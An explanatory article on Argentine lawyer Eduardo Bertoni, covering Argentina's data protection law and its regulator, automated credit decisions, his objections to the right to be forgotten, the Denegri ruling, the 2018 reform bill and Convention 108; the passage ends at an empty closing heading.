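# Eduardo Bertoni on AI, privacy and human rights in Latin America

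## Who is Eduardo Bertoni, and what law does he work with?

Eduardo Bertoni is an Argentine lawyer who works on freedom of expression, privacy and the public's right to see government records. He has monitored press freedom across the Americas and headed Argentina's data protection authority, and he now directs a human rights centre at American University in Washington. In a 2014 essay, he objected to the European right to be forgotten, which lets people make search engines remove certain links from the results for their name. As a regulator, he promoted Argentina's entry into Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, and a 2018 bill to replace the country's data protection law. He has since argued that existing human rights cover technology that reads brain activity. He has written little solely about artificial intelligence, and that work relies mostly on law that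 predates the technology.

### From press freedom to data protection

Bertoni holds a doctorate in law from the University of Buenos Aires and a master's degree in international policy from George Washington University. From 2002 to 2005 he was Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, part of the Organization of American States (OAS). The rapporteur watches how governments in the region treat speech and the press, reports on it, and advises the Commission on complaints.

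He then ran the Due Process of Law Foundation, a Washington organisation that works on the independence and openness of Latin American courts. The foundation's profile page, *Eduardo Bertoni*, dates his time there from 2006 to 2009. American University's profile, also titled *Eduardo Bertoni*, has him there "until May, 2006", which cannot be right because he signed the foundation's *2008 Annual Report* as executive director. Some of the work there was related to his later job. In July 2008 he went to Lima to observe the trial of Peru's former president Alberto Fujimori, mainly to check whether the court was keeping the public informed. That same year the foundation advised the OAS's legal committee on principles about access to public information.

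Bertoni went back to Argentina in 2009. At Palermo University's law school in Buenos Aires he founded CELE, a research centre on free expression and access to information, and became its first director.

Bertoni turned to privacy in 2016, when the government made him temporary head of the National Directorate for Personal Data Protection, an office inside the Ministry of Justice. The law firm Marval reported the appointment, effective 16 February, in *New General Director of the Personal Data Protection Authority* (2016). A year later he was the government's candidate to lead a new body, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (AAIP). The chief of cabinet attended the public hearing on his candidacy that August, according to a press digest from the Gobierno de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires (2017).

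He took office under a decree of 29 August 2017 and served a little over three years of a five-year term. He resigned on 19 October 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021. These dates come from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Proyecto de Declaración* (2021), a draft declaration in which legislators complained that the post was still vacant. The government had proposed a replacement. Everyone who spoke at the candidate's hearing opposed him, and the executive then neither appointed him nor proposed anyone else.

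Bertoni had moved to the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights, a research and training body. According to Beccar Varela and Rosati (2020), in *Data Protection and Access to Public Information*, he began as alternate representative in its South American office in Montevideo. He represented that office until December 2023. He then became director of the Center for Human Rights and Humanitarian Law, a post he still holds. On his appointment, he told the American University Washington College of Law, in *Eduardo Bertoni Joins AUWCL as Director of the Center for Human Rights*, that "human rights are at risk today".

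### Law 25.326 and habeas data

Suppose a woman in Córdoba applies for a loan online and the bank's software turns her down within seconds, using a credit bureau's file that still shows a debt she paid off three years ago. This is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that a computer system makes by processing data.

Her first resource is data protection law, which governs how others may collect and use personal information and gives rights to the people described by it. Argentina's version, the Congreso de la Nación's *Ley 25.326* (2000), draws on European models of the 1990s and does not mention AI. It still covers her case because its definitions are broad. Personal data means information of any kind about an identifiable person. Processing means any systematic operation on such data, electronic or not, including storing, relating and evaluating it. A credit score is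 an evaluation of data about a named person, so whoever computes it is processing personal data, whether by hand or with a neural network. The law covers a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a list of names for the same reason, although the police may process data without consent where their legal duties strictly require it.

In a June 2019 column for the newspaper La Nación, Bertoni (2019) wrote that people use "artificial intelligence" to mean mass data collection, algorithms that turn inputs into outputs, or machines that learn, and that AI and personal data are closely linked in all of these senses. This is true of systems that score or identify people, but it is a bit sweeping, since a weather model doesn't need personal data.

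She can ask the bureau for everything it holds on her, and it must answer in plain language within ten days. She can also find out which assessments of her it has passed on in the past six months. In the bureau's answer, she finds the old debt. A credit bureau may keep data on a person's solvency for five years, but only for two once the debtor has paid, so the entry should have been deleted a year ago. She demands its deletion, and the bureau has five working days to comply.

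If it refuses, she can go to court with an action of habeas data. Article 43 of the Constitution lets any person sue to learn what a public data bank, or a private one that supplies reports, holds about them. They can also sue to have false or discriminatory data corrected, deleted or kept confidential. She may sue where she lives, but she has to say why she thinks the file covers her and what is wrong with it. The judge then orders the bureau to produce the data, normally within five working days, and the bureau cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality except to protect journalistic sources. If the error is obvious, the judge can block the entry while the case is pending.

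She can also complain to the regulator, which since 2017 has been the AAIP. It can demand documents and the programs a company uses to process data, and it can enter premises with a judge's permission. It can also issue a warning, suspend or close a database, and fine the owner between 1,000 and 100,000 pesos. Inflation has reduced the value of these fines, and by September 2019 the maximum was worth less than 2,000 US dollars. The AAIP's listed powers do not include awarding damages or making a bank lend.

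That last gap matters most for her. Article 20 of the statute deals with decisions by computer, but it covers only court rulings and administrative acts. If a ministry refused her a benefit solely because software had profiled her conduct or personality, the refusal would be void, but a private bank can legally turn her down on that basis. Once the bureau has deleted the old debt, she can apply again. If the software rejects her again using accurate data, she has very little recourse left under Law 25.326. She has no general right to a human review or to learn how the model weighed the data.

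### What the American Convention adds

The American Convention on Human Rights is a 1969 treaty that binds states. It does not mention credit files or databases, but four of its guarantees bear on her case: privacy (article 11), freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information (article 13), equality before the law (article 24) and due process (article 8). Argentina's Constitution has given the Convention constitutional rank since 1994, so an ordinary judge there can apply it. When the Instituto de Estudios Legislativos examined Cuidar, the government's pandemic app, it based the right to privacy on both the Constitution and treaties of that rank.

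The example changes if every line in the woman's file is correct, but the software marks down applicants from her neighbourhood, where most families are Bolivian immigrants. She has no false entry to delete, but an equality argument still works in an Argentine court, because the state's duties extend to protecting people from discrimination by private companies. Due process helps her less against a private bank, since article 8 is about how courts and public authorities decide on people's rights. It would help a good deal against a state agency that refused her a subsidised loan without giving reasons or a way to contest the refusal.

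If the Argentine courts fail her, she can file a complaint against Argentina for not protecting her, but not against the bank. The complaint goes first to the Inter-American Commission in Washington, which checks that she has exhausted the courts at home. The Commission can broker a settlement, find a violation and recommend remedies, and in urgent cases ask the state for protective measures. It also reports on whole countries and appoints rapporteurs, which is how Bertoni came to work for it. If a state ignores the recommendations, the Commission can take the case to the Inter-American Court in San José, Costa Rica, provided the state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, as Argentina has. The woman cannot take the case there herself. The Court's judgments bind the state, and it can order compensation or a change in the law. The process takes years, so it is little help with one refused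 loan. It matters mainly for the precedents it sets, which national judges then have to take into account.

One of those precedents, Claude Reyes v. Chile (2006), is close to Bertoni's own work. In it, the Court recognised a right of access to public information. The Convention has no article on government files, so the judges based the right on article 13, which covers seeking and receiving information. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, an Argentine group that filed a brief in the case, recalls the ruling in its *Observaciones de la ADC a la candidatura propuesta para la Dirección* (2021).

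### Privacy and openness under one roof

Argentina did not plan for one body to oversee both rights. In 2000 Congress voted for a data protection regulator with functional autonomy. The president vetoed that clause, saying the budget had no money for a new decentralised body, and the regulator became a directorate in the Ministry of Justice. It stayed there for about sixteen years, responsible for policing the government's databases as well as everyone else's.

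A different law, the 2016 access to information statute (Law 27.275), created the AAIP. The statute's original wording, reproduced in the Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Naturaleza jurídica del órgano administrativo* (2021), made the agency responsible only for access to information. Bertoni joined in August 2017, when that was still its only role. Four weeks later the president issued an emergency decree, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Decreto 746/2017* (2017), that added data protection to the agency's duties. In November the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Decreto Nacional 899/2017* (2017) replaced the directorate he had been running with the AAIP. The decrees contain little explanation of why the two roles belong together. One clear advantage is that the AAIP already had the autonomy that the 2000 veto had denied the data regulator, so the government could provide it without paying for another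 institution.

A better reason in principle is that both rights concern who may see a record. Two of the agency's decisions from 2020 show the range of its cases. In one, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (2020) considered a man's claim that the Ministry of Social Development had not met its duties under the access law. In the other, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (2020) heard an appeal from a man whose data protection complaint had been dismissed by its own privacy staff, and held that the director had to consider the substance of the complaint.

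The two rights can conflict over a single record. Suppose a journalist asks a ministry for the list of people who receive a disability payment. The names would show whether officials' relatives are on it, but they would also disclose health information about everyone else, which is among the sensitive data that Law 25.326 protects most strictly. The usual solution is to remove anything that identifies a person, but then the journalist can check only the totals, not whether relatives are on the list. A single agency responsible for both rights has to resolve such conflicts itself instead of disputing them with another regulator, and it can develop a consistent approach. The risk is that it habitually favors one right, with no separate body to defend the other.

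### What he expects of public institutions

Bertoni assessed the agency in La Nación on 2 September 2019, as it neared its second anniversary. He began with survey results. Only 39% of people knew they had a right of access to public information, and two in three of those had ever used it. For data protection, 34% knew of the right, and 22% knew how to complain about a breach. Yet almost 90% considered data protection important, and more than 83% said the same of access to information.

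Bertoni concluded from this that the agency had a duty to inform people of their rights, since nobody can fully exercise a right they have never heard of. He wanted clear guides, social media campaigns, and posters and leaflets at the front desks of public offices. He also wrote that the agency had sanctioned a major global internet company, investigated public bodies over their handling of personal data, and ordered the government to release information regardless of the official's rank, all of which would have seemed unheard of a few years earlier. He was describing an agency he directed, and he gave no count of cases and did not name the company. Because fines were so low, the sanction probably mattered more as a signal than as a penalty. He did say plainly, though, that the work so far was not enough.

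In another La Nación column, *Critical Expressions and Self-Censorship*, from July 2025, Bertoni (2025) disputes the claim that free expression must be healthy because the press and social media are full of criticism of those in power. He had heard this claim repeatedly in the twenty years since he left the rapporteur's post. He thinks it relies on the wrong measure, because if people need unusual courage or money to criticise the government, the criticism they voice reveals little about what they hold back. In his view, free expression depends on whether institutions, and the attitude of those who run them, leave people free of the fear of arbitrary reprisals.

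Bertoni concedes that self-censorship is slow to develop and hard to measure. He mentions empirical studies that link lasting fear of retaliation to silence, but doesn't name any. He therefore focuses on the policies and official attitudes that could lead people to censor themselves. Because these are visible at once, he holds that they should be denounced before anyone can prove that self-censorship has occurred. This is a demanding standard for a government, and applying it requires distinguishing a reprisal from a politician's mere reply, which is difficult. Bertoni offers little guidance on how to do so beyond the word "arbitrary" and a warning about acts "of dubious or no legal basis".

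## Why does he object to the right to be forgotten?

Bertoni thinks the right to be forgotten makes information harder for ordinary people to find and leaves search companies to choose what to hide, without erasing anything. He set out this view in September 2014, four months after the Court of Justice of the European Union created the right in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*.

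### The Google Spain ruling

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts. One of the debtors was Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put its archive online, and a Google search for his name brought up the notices, although he had settled the debt years before. In 2009 he asked the newspaper to take them down, but it refused because it had published them lawfully. He then turned to Google and, in 2010, to Spain's data protection agency, which sided with him. Google challenged the decision in court, and the Spanish judges asked the EU Court how to interpret the 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR has since replaced.

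Google argued that it neither knew about nor controlled the personal data on other people's pages. The Court disagreed, holding that a search engine has its own duties because it collects, stores and organises that data for its own purposes. Anyone who searches for a name can get a profile of that person that would otherwise be very hard to put together.

People can therefore have links removed from the results for their name if the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", given the purpose of the search engine's processing and the time that has passed. They don't have to show harm, and they can do this even if the information is true and was lawfully published. As a rule, their rights outweigh both the company's profits and the public's interest in finding the page through their name, unless that public interest is especially strong, for instance because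 of the person's role in public life. The Court saw no such interest in Costeja's sixteen-year-old notices, though it left the final check to the Spanish judges.

The notices themselves stayed online. A newspaper may be able to rely on the directive's exemption for journalism, which does not seem to cover a search engine. The Court also thought a search listing could intrude on privacy more than the original page. It reasoned that people would have little protection if they first had to get every publisher to delete the page, because copies spread easily and many publishers are outside the reach of EU law.

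Removal applies only to searches for the person's name. Someone who searches for the auction itself can still find the notice.

### Would it protect the dictatorships' officials?

*The Right to Be Forgotten* (Bertoni, 2014) begins with a remark by a Latin American colleague, who found the name itself an affront to a region that had spent decades seeking the truth about its military dictatorships. Bertoni agreed, writing that it would be an enormous insult to the region's history if people involved in massive human rights violations could have a search engine hide the record because it was out of date.

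The essay does not mention the public-interest exception, which would stop most requests of this kind from people who had held power, such as former ministers or police chiefs, because they had a role in public life. Google refused such a request in Europe from a high-ranking Hungarian official who wanted it to remove articles about a decades-old criminal conviction.

The exception is less reliable for little-known people, such as a prison guard or a junior officer. In *Democracy in the Digital Age*, Botero Marino, Camilleri and Cortés (2017) imagine a man living in Poland who asks for the removal of links about something that happened forty years ago in a Central American village. He says that the courts have dealt with it and that he wants to rebuild his life. The official in Warsaw has thousands of other requests and may not realise that the event was the El Mozote massacre, one of the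 worst atrocities of El Salvador's civil war. The example assumes that a European decision would change search results worldwide, but it shows that the exception works only if the person applying it knows the history.

### His three objections

Bertoni's first objection is that the right treats people unequally. The page stays where it was, so people who know where to look can still read it, while those who depend on a search engine cannot. The Court would probably agree, since it based its ruling on the fact that many users would never find such a page without a search engine. Any delisting that protects someone's privacy must create this gap. But the gap is narrower than Bertoni suggests when he describes the right as one "to not be indexed by a search engine", because the page remains in the index and other search terms still lead to it. The remaining objection is that delisting works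 best against people who are merely curious. A bank or an employer with money for a background check can go straight to the newspaper's archive.

He also objects that private companies now decide what the public can find. He accuses Google of having "decided to accept" the role of censor, which is a little unfair because Google had fought the case and lost. But his objection to the procedure is strong. If Google refuses a request, the person who made it can appeal to a regulator or a court, and Google risks a fine. If Google agrees, it doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone, and the newspaper has no say. In 2016 Spain's regulator fined Google for telling publishers about removals. Wrongful removals are therefore much less likely to be discovered than wrongful refusals.

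Early figures show that companies did not accept every removal request. Botero Marino and colleagues report that Google received requests covering about 1.9 million web addresses between May 2014 and October 2017 and removed some 826,000 of them, or roughly 43%. Microsoft accepted about 39% of its requests. Those rates do not show whether the companies removed the right links, and outsiders have no good way to check.

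Bertoni's last objection is that a search in Madrid would now give different results from the same search in Bogotá, which he calls an unacceptable disparity between the planet's inhabitants. The 2014 judgment had not settled where removals should apply. France's regulator wanted them to apply worldwide, and in 2016 it fined Google 100,000 euros for limiting them to the European versions of its search engine. Google's challenge to the fine led to *C-507/17*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 24 September 2019.

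The Court held that EU law requires a search engine to remove the links from its versions for all member states, but not from its other versions. The search engine must also prevent users inside the EU from reaching the links through a foreign version, or at least seriously discourage them. The judges noted that many countries do not recognise the right, and that the balance between privacy and access to information varies around the world.

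The 2019 ruling made the disparity Bertoni had described the normal rule. But his complaint has a difficulty, because worldwide removal would have ended the disparity by hiding the links in Bogotá as well as Madrid. Under the ruling, the person in Bogotá can see more than the person in Madrid, so the loss falls mainly on Europeans. That is much better from a Latin American point of view, but it is not guaranteed, because the Court added that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal. A national regulator or court may still order it after weighing the rights involved.

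### Zittrain's alternative

Bertoni asks why anyone still supports the right to be forgotten if its problems are so easy to see. He borrows an answer from Peter Fleischer, a privacy lawyer who advised Google. Fleischer called the right a successful political slogan that works like a Rorschach test, because people see whatever they want in it. Judges and legislators see privacy, while defenders of free expression see lost information.

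As an alternative, Bertoni turns to Jonathan Zittrain, who wrote a book on the future of the internet. Zittrain suggested that the solution was probably a structure connecting those who publish information with the people it describes, rather than a legal right. Bertoni develops this into a proposal he sums up as "More information, not less." He thinks people who feel wronged by something online should be able to contest it directly, using a tool that the search engine provides.

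A reply would have suited Costeja fairly well. A note beside the link saying that he had paid the debt would have made the record more accurate, and nobody would have lost access to it. A reply does much less for someone harmed by a true and complete account of something painful, since it only draws more attention to the account. Bertoni doesn't explain who would check the replies or how prominently a search engine would have to show them. Botero Marino and colleagues also recommend replies, warnings and added context, but they accept that some material needs more, and suggest that the law could allow tighter limits for categories such as revenge porn, credit records and court records.

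### Colombia's former guerrillas

The memory of past violence can also be a reason to support delisting. In *Perspectives for a 'right to be forgotten'*, an article for the International Bar Association, Martinez (2023) argues for delisting on behalf of former members of the FARC, the guerrilla army that signed a peace agreement with Colombia's government. The agreement depends on these people finding work and living among their neighbours. An employer who searches for an applicant's name may find a mugshot or an old report of a minor crime, which can be enough for the employer to reject them.

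Martinez would give the right only to low-ranking members. News about commanders or about crimes against humanity would stay, because it may always matter to the public. She answers the worry about historical truth by pointing out that the articles would remain online, and that the peace tribunal's hearings and judgments and the reports of the Centre for Historical Memory would still document the war. She also cites an analysis of nearly 220,000 European requests, which found that fewer than 5% concerned criminals, politicians or prominent public figures. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but 5% could be up to 11,000 requests, and the share might be far higher in a country emerging from civil war.

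Her argument answers the colleague's remark well, because it shows that a society can want both a full record of a war and a way back for people who played small parts in it. It is weaker on how to tell those people from the ones who played larger parts, since investigators may not yet know what a low-ranking fighter did early in a peace process. The safeguards she lists are also mostly official, whereas much of the distrust of forgetting in Latin America comes from governments that wrote false official histories. Independent journalism helps protect against such histories, and delisting makes it harder to find.

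Botero Marino and colleagues make a more careful version of Bertoni's complaint about private censorship, based on the American Convention. Catalina Botero Marino was the OAS rapporteur for free expression from 2008 to 2014, and Google paid for the paper but agreed not to interfere with its conclusions. She and her colleagues argue that in the inter-American system, whoever wants to restrict information must prove the need for the restriction under a clear and precise law. A court or a similarly independent body must decide, after hearing the publisher. The European system puts the burden on those who want to keep the link, and uses vague words such as "irrelevant" and "excessive".

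They would still accept some delisting, through a procedure with precise criteria and a fair hearing for both sides. Like Martinez, they would never let it cover serious wrongdoing by the powerful. They disagree with her mainly over the test, because she wants to adopt the European wording, which they consider too vague.

Colombia's Constitutional Court tried another approach in 2015, in a case about an article in the newspaper El Tiempo that linked someone to human trafficking. The digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2015) reports that the judges considered it prior censorship to order Google to block the article. They instead ordered the newspaper to make it unfindable through search engines. This addresses Bertoni's complaint about private companies, because a court makes the decision and the publisher is involved. But it may hide more than the European remedy does, because the article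 disappears from all searches, not just searches for a person's name.

### Denegri v. Google

Argentina's courts considered the question in a case brought by Natalia Denegri, a television presenter and producer. In the 1990s she was involved in the "Cóppola case", a criminal investigation that ended with a federal judge being removed from office and convicted. She was never charged, and the appeal court noted that she may have been a victim of the fraudulent investigation. She became famous by discussing the case on talk shows, where guests shouted and fought. More than twenty years later she asked the courts to make Google remove the videos and articles that came up under her name. She relied on the Costeja ruling and did not deny that the material was genuine.

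A civil judge partly agreed in February 2020. He ordered Google to unlink her name from any images or videos at least twenty years old that showed her fighting, arguing loudly, singing, dancing or talking about her private life. The appeal court upheld the order. It kept coverage of the criminal case searchable because of its public interest, but considered the quarrels grotesque and of no value as information. The judges also reasoned that if credit law let old debts disappear from a person's file, someone who had merely appeared on bad television should get no less protection.

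Bertoni was still running the AAIP when the first ruling came. No decision or public statement by him on delisting is known from his years there, so it is unclear whether he would have applied his 2014 objections as a regulator.

Before the Supreme Court ruled, Levy Daniel argued in *Argentina* (2022) that the order failed a basic requirement of the inter-American system because no Argentine law provided for a right to be forgotten. Bills to create one had failed in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Uruguay.

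On 28 June 2022, the Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación) unanimously reversed the order in *Denegri, Natalia Ruth c/ Google Inc. s/ derechos personalísimos*. It treated delisting as a serious restriction on speech and presumed it unconstitutional. Denegri was and remained a public figure, the information was true, and the subject was of public interest. The judges held that the passage of time alone does not change this, and that deciding otherwise would endanger history and "social memory". They also refused to give the programmes less protection for being vulgar, because protection would then depend on a judge's taste.

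Much of this fits Bertoni's essay. The Court accepted that removing a search result differs from deleting a page, but said it could affect public debate just as seriously. Bertoni makes a similar point about people who rely on search engines. But his complaint about private companies had little to do with this case, because judges had ordered the removal and Google had resisted it. The judges' test was, if anything, vaguer than the European one.

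The Supreme Court still allowed that, in wholly exceptional cases, a court may order search engines to block content if a person proves that it is unlawful and harms them. This exception would not help Costeja, because the notices about him were lawful.

The ruling is weak on consent. The Court reasoned that Denegri had willingly appeared on television and so could not complain of a breach of privacy. Nieto (2023), in *Comentario al fallo de la Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación*, replies that Denegri could not have agreed in 1996 to a listing on Google, which was founded in 1998. Nieto adds that Argentine law does not allow anyone to presume such consent and lets a person withdraw it. According to La Voz de San Justo's *Derecho al olvido*, Denegri told the press that she had been a vulnerable minor at the time, but the Court noted that her lawsuit had not claimed that her consent was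 defective.

The judges were also uneasy about how Google ranks its results. The company's lawyer had told them at the hearing that the order depends on what Google considers relevant to each user, and that this criterion is not "neutral". The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación observed that such a ranking can shape what people believe about a person, and called for algorithms that users can understand. It mentioned that artificial intelligence raises similar questions but did not rule on them. The court's observation about ranking complicates Bertoni's second objection, because a company that ranks search results was already deciding what most people would find before anyone could ask it to remove a link.

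## What did he try to change in Argentina's data protection law?

Bertoni wanted to replace Law 25.326, which Congress passed in 2000. His office drafted a new law modeled on European rules, and the government sent a version of it to Congress in September 2018, but neither chamber passed it. His achievements were smaller. In January 2019 he signed a resolution that reinterpreted the old law, and the following month Argentina joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

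### The 2018 bill

Bertoni began working on reform of the law in 2016, at the Ministry of Justice directorate that he ran before the AAIP replaced it. He described the process in a 2017 article with Sofía Domínguez Barandica, a legal adviser at the AAIP, which they updated for the *Revista Uruguaya de Protección de Datos Personales* (2019), the journal of Uruguay's data protection regulator, URCDP. The directorate held meetings with 18 companies and trade associations, 13 academics and other individuals, and seven civil society organisations. All the participants agreed that the law needed reform, and most wanted looser rules on consent, because people who use online services all day can't realistically read a request every time. That is a fair point, but the majority partly reflects who took part, including Google, Facebook and two banking associations.

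The directorate wrote a draft, asked for public comments in early 2017 and revised it. The parts on credit reporting and the regulator then changed substantially as the text went through other government departments. President Mauricio Macri and his chief of cabinet signed the final version, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Mensaje Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2018). The government's bill therefore differs from Bertoni's draft, though he and Domínguez Barandica defend it in their article.

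The government's main motive was trade. Since 2003 Argentina has had an adequacy decision, a European Commission finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely from the EU. The GDPR set a higher standard, and the government feared that Argentina's law from 2000 would not meet it. Bertoni and Domínguez Barandica insist that the bill was by no means an exact copy of the GDPR.

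For the woman in Córdoba whose loan application a bank's software refused, the most important change was a new right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing if they had harmful legal effects or significantly harmed her in some other way. Unlike the existing rule, this right would have covered decisions by private companies.

The bill's exceptions removed most of this right. The loan applicant could not object if the decision was necessary for a contract, if a law authorised it, or if she had expressly consented. A loan is a contract, and a bank can make every applicant tick a consent box, so she would probably have lost the right by applying. The bank would still have had to take "adequate" measures to protect her, but the bill did not define them. The GDPR has much the same exceptions, but its minimum safeguards include human intervention and a way to contest the decision.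 The bill omitted those minimum safeguards, which would have helped her most.

A more modest rule would have helped her more. If a bank refused her credit because of a credit report, it would have had to tell her so, name the bureau and give her a copy of the report. She would have seen the old debt without asking. But the bureau would have had ten working days to correct it, instead of the five allowed by the present law.

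The bill would arguably have weakened people's protection when the state makes decisions about them. It would have repealed the rule that voids administrative acts based solely on a computer profile. People would have been left with only the new right to object, which they could not use if a law authorised the decision.

The bill also required impact assessments. Before using software to score applicants, a bank would have had to describe the system, judge whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out its safeguards. The same duty applied to large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records. If the assessment showed a high risk, the bank had to report to the AAIP before going ahead, and the agency could open an investigation. This was probably the bill's most useful provision for automated systems, because it applied before a bank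 had used the software to refuse anyone. But the bank did not have to publish the assessment or wait for approval, so the provision's effect depended largely on whether the AAIP had the staff to read the assessments.

Organisations that suffered a data breach would have had to notify the AAIP within 72 hours where possible, unless the breach was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk was high, they would also have had to tell the people affected, in plain language, what had happened and how to protect themselves.

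The maximum fine would have risen from 100,000 pesos to 500 times the monthly minimum wage, or nearly 42 years of minimum-wage pay. Because the new limit was tied to wages, inflation would not have eroded it as it had the old one. A fine of that size would be serious for a small lender but minor for a multinational, which can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover under the GDPR. The AAIP would also have been able to suspend a company's data processing for up to six months.

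None of these penalties applied to public bodies. If a ministry broke the law, the AAIP could only refer the matter to the competent authority for investigation. Derechos Digitales' *How and who takes care of our data?* (2022) later reported complaints that the public sector was the worst offender against Argentina's data protection law.

The rules on deletion come closest to Bertoni's earlier writing. People could ask an organisation to delete their data, but not if the processing was necessary for freedom of expression and information. The government noted that the GDPR lets regulators order deletion, but said it had deliberately left the removal of content to judges. This only partly addresses his 2014 complaint that private companies decide what the public can find, because the company would still have decided each request first.

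In Argentina, a bill expires if neither chamber passes it by the end of the parliamentary year after the one in which it was introduced. This bill's deadline was March 2020, after Macri had lost the presidency. Even a quick vote would have changed little during Bertoni's term, because the law would not apply until two years after its publication.

### Resolution 4/2019

While the bill was before Congress, the agency could still say how it interpreted the existing law. AAIP's *Resolución 4/2019* (2019) made a set of criteria binding on everyone covered by Law 25.326. The agency explained that public and private bodies had asked it for guidance. But several of the criteria, listed in the annex, AAIP's *Criterios orientadores e indicadores de mejores prácticas* (2019), repeat the bill's wording almost exactly, so Bertoni in effect brought in parts of the reform without waiting for a vote.

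One of them defines biometric data as personal data that come from specific technical processing, concern a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The numerical template that recognition software makes from a photograph of a face is therefore biometric data, but the ordinary photograph is not.

Biometric data count as sensitive only if they can reveal something else that others could use to discriminate, such as ethnic origin or health. A fingerprint template would usually not be sensitive. A face template is harder to classify, since software may be able to estimate ethnic origin from it. The GDPR is stricter and gives special protection to any biometric data that an organisation uses to identify someone. The Argentine government later moved in that direction with a draft law that, according to El Cronista's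 *Datos personales*, classified biometric data as sensitive.

The criterion on automated decisions matters more to the woman in Córdoba. If an organisation makes a decision based solely on automated processing, and the decision harms her significantly, she can ask for an explanation of the logic applied. In her case, she would ask the bank. A useful answer would tell her that the software used her income, her years in her job and her past debts, and that the old debt put her below the cut-off. The bank might prefer to send a general description of its scoring model. The criterion refers to the logic of "that decision", which favours an explanation specific to her case, but it doesn't set out what an explanation must contain.

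With a good explanation, she could find the error, or learn that her neighbourhood had counted against her, which would be evidence for a discrimination claim. That is more than the text of the law alone gives her. But she can't demand that a person review the decision, and the bank doesn't have to reconsider it. The bank also doesn't have to tell her that software made the decision, so she may not know that she can ask for an explanation.

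The criterion is also easy to get around. If an employee glances at the score and clicks "refuse", the bank can argue that the decision was not based solely on automated processing. If the credit bureau calculates the score and the bank just applies a cut-off, the bureau can say that it made no decision, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the score works.

The legal basis is also weak. The agency relied on article 15 of Law 25.326, which requires an organisation answering a request for data to explain the terms it uses in plain language. A court might not accept that this includes a duty to explain how a computer reached a decision.

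### Convention 108 and 108+

In 2017 Argentina asked the Council of Europe for an invitation to join Convention 108, a treaty and therefore harder to undo than an agency's resolution. The law approving it was before the lower house in October 2018, as Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *O.D. Nº 550* (2018) records, and Argentina became a party in February 2019. It signed the modernised version, 108+, later that year. Unlike the bill, the treaty survived the change of president. The next government asked Congress to approve 108+ in Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Protocolo Modificatorio del Convenio para la Protección de las Personas* (2020), and Argentina ratified it in 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

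The 1981 text lets people find out what data an organisation holds on them and have errors corrected, but it has no rule on automated decisions. Article 9 of 108+ adds a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects you and is based solely on automated processing, unless someone considers your views. It also lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them.

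On paper, this protects the woman in Córdoba better than the 2018 bill. A state may make an exception to the first right by law, with suitable safeguards, but there is no general exception for contracts or consent. The right to know the reasoning applies even when a decision isn't fully automated, so the bank could not avoid it by simply having an employee approve the decision.

But she cannot rely on 108+ until it enters into force, which requires ratification by 38 parties to the original convention. It had not reached that number by early 2025. Until it does, the 1981 convention and its 2001 protocol bind Argentina instead.

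### Does joining the treaty help with the EU?

Bertoni argued in *Convention 108 and the GDPR* (2020) that joining Convention 108 counts towards an EU adequacy decision. The GDPR required the European Commission to review its older adequacy decisions, including Argentina's. In such a review, the Commission must consider a country's laws and respect for rights, whether it has an independent data protection authority, and its international commitments. Under Recital 105, one of the introductory passages that guide how to read the GDPR, those commitments include accession to Convention 108, which "should be taken into account".

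He adds that Europeans wrote 108+ and the GDPR in parallel and took care to keep them consistent. A country that adopts 108+ has therefore covered much of the GDPR. Bertoni quotes the Australian scholar Graham Greenleaf, who called the standards of 108+ "GDPR Lite" and thought that meeting them might come close to adequacy in practice. Bertoni understates the overlap when he lists impact assessments and the duty to demonstrate compliance among the things missing from 108+, because its article 10 contains a version of both.

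He doesn't claim that accession is enough. Article 14 of 108+ lets a regional bloc with common rules restrict transfers to other parties, an exception he says seems tailor-made for the EU.

His evidence from Latin America is weaker than his reading of the texts. He suggests that it may be no coincidence that two of the region's three parties to the convention, Argentina and Uruguay, also had adequacy decisions. But both countries got those decisions before they joined. Argentina had its decision sixteen years earlier, and Uruguay got its decision in 2012 and joined in 2013, though it had already asked for an invitation. Mexico, the third party, joined in 2018 and had no adequacy decision when he wrote. Japan, the only country to have gained one under the GDPR by then, had not joined the convention. This record better fits the idea that membership helps a country keep its adequacy status than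 the idea that it helps a country gain it.

Bertoni warns that some of his findings may be "provisional or speculative", because most decisions under the GDPR were still pending. He also discloses in his notes that he was head of the AAIP while the Commission was reviewing Argentina, and that two of the agency's legal advisers drafted parts of the article. His position made him unlikely to conclude that joining had been pointless, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

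On 15 January 2024, the European Commission published its *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decisions* (2024), in which Argentina kept its status. Marval's *La Comisión Europea ratifica que la Argentina tiene legislación adecuada* reports that the Commission welcomed Argentina's accession to both versions of the convention. The Commission also emphasised the AAIP's independence and the rules and binding opinions the agency had used to keep the old law up to date, a description that fits Resolution 4/2019.

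So Bertoni was right that accession would count, but nobody outside the Commission can tell how much. It was clearly not essential. IAPP's *European Commission upholds 11 adequacy decisions* reports that every country and territory under review kept its status, including Canada, Israel and New Zealand, which have not joined the convention.

In support of the 2018 bill, the government had told Congress that Argentina needed a new law to stay in line with European standards, but Argentina passed the review without one. The Commission noted that a newer bill could consolidate the country's progress, but Congress has less reason to hurry now that the data can keep flowing.

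### Copying Europe without enforcement

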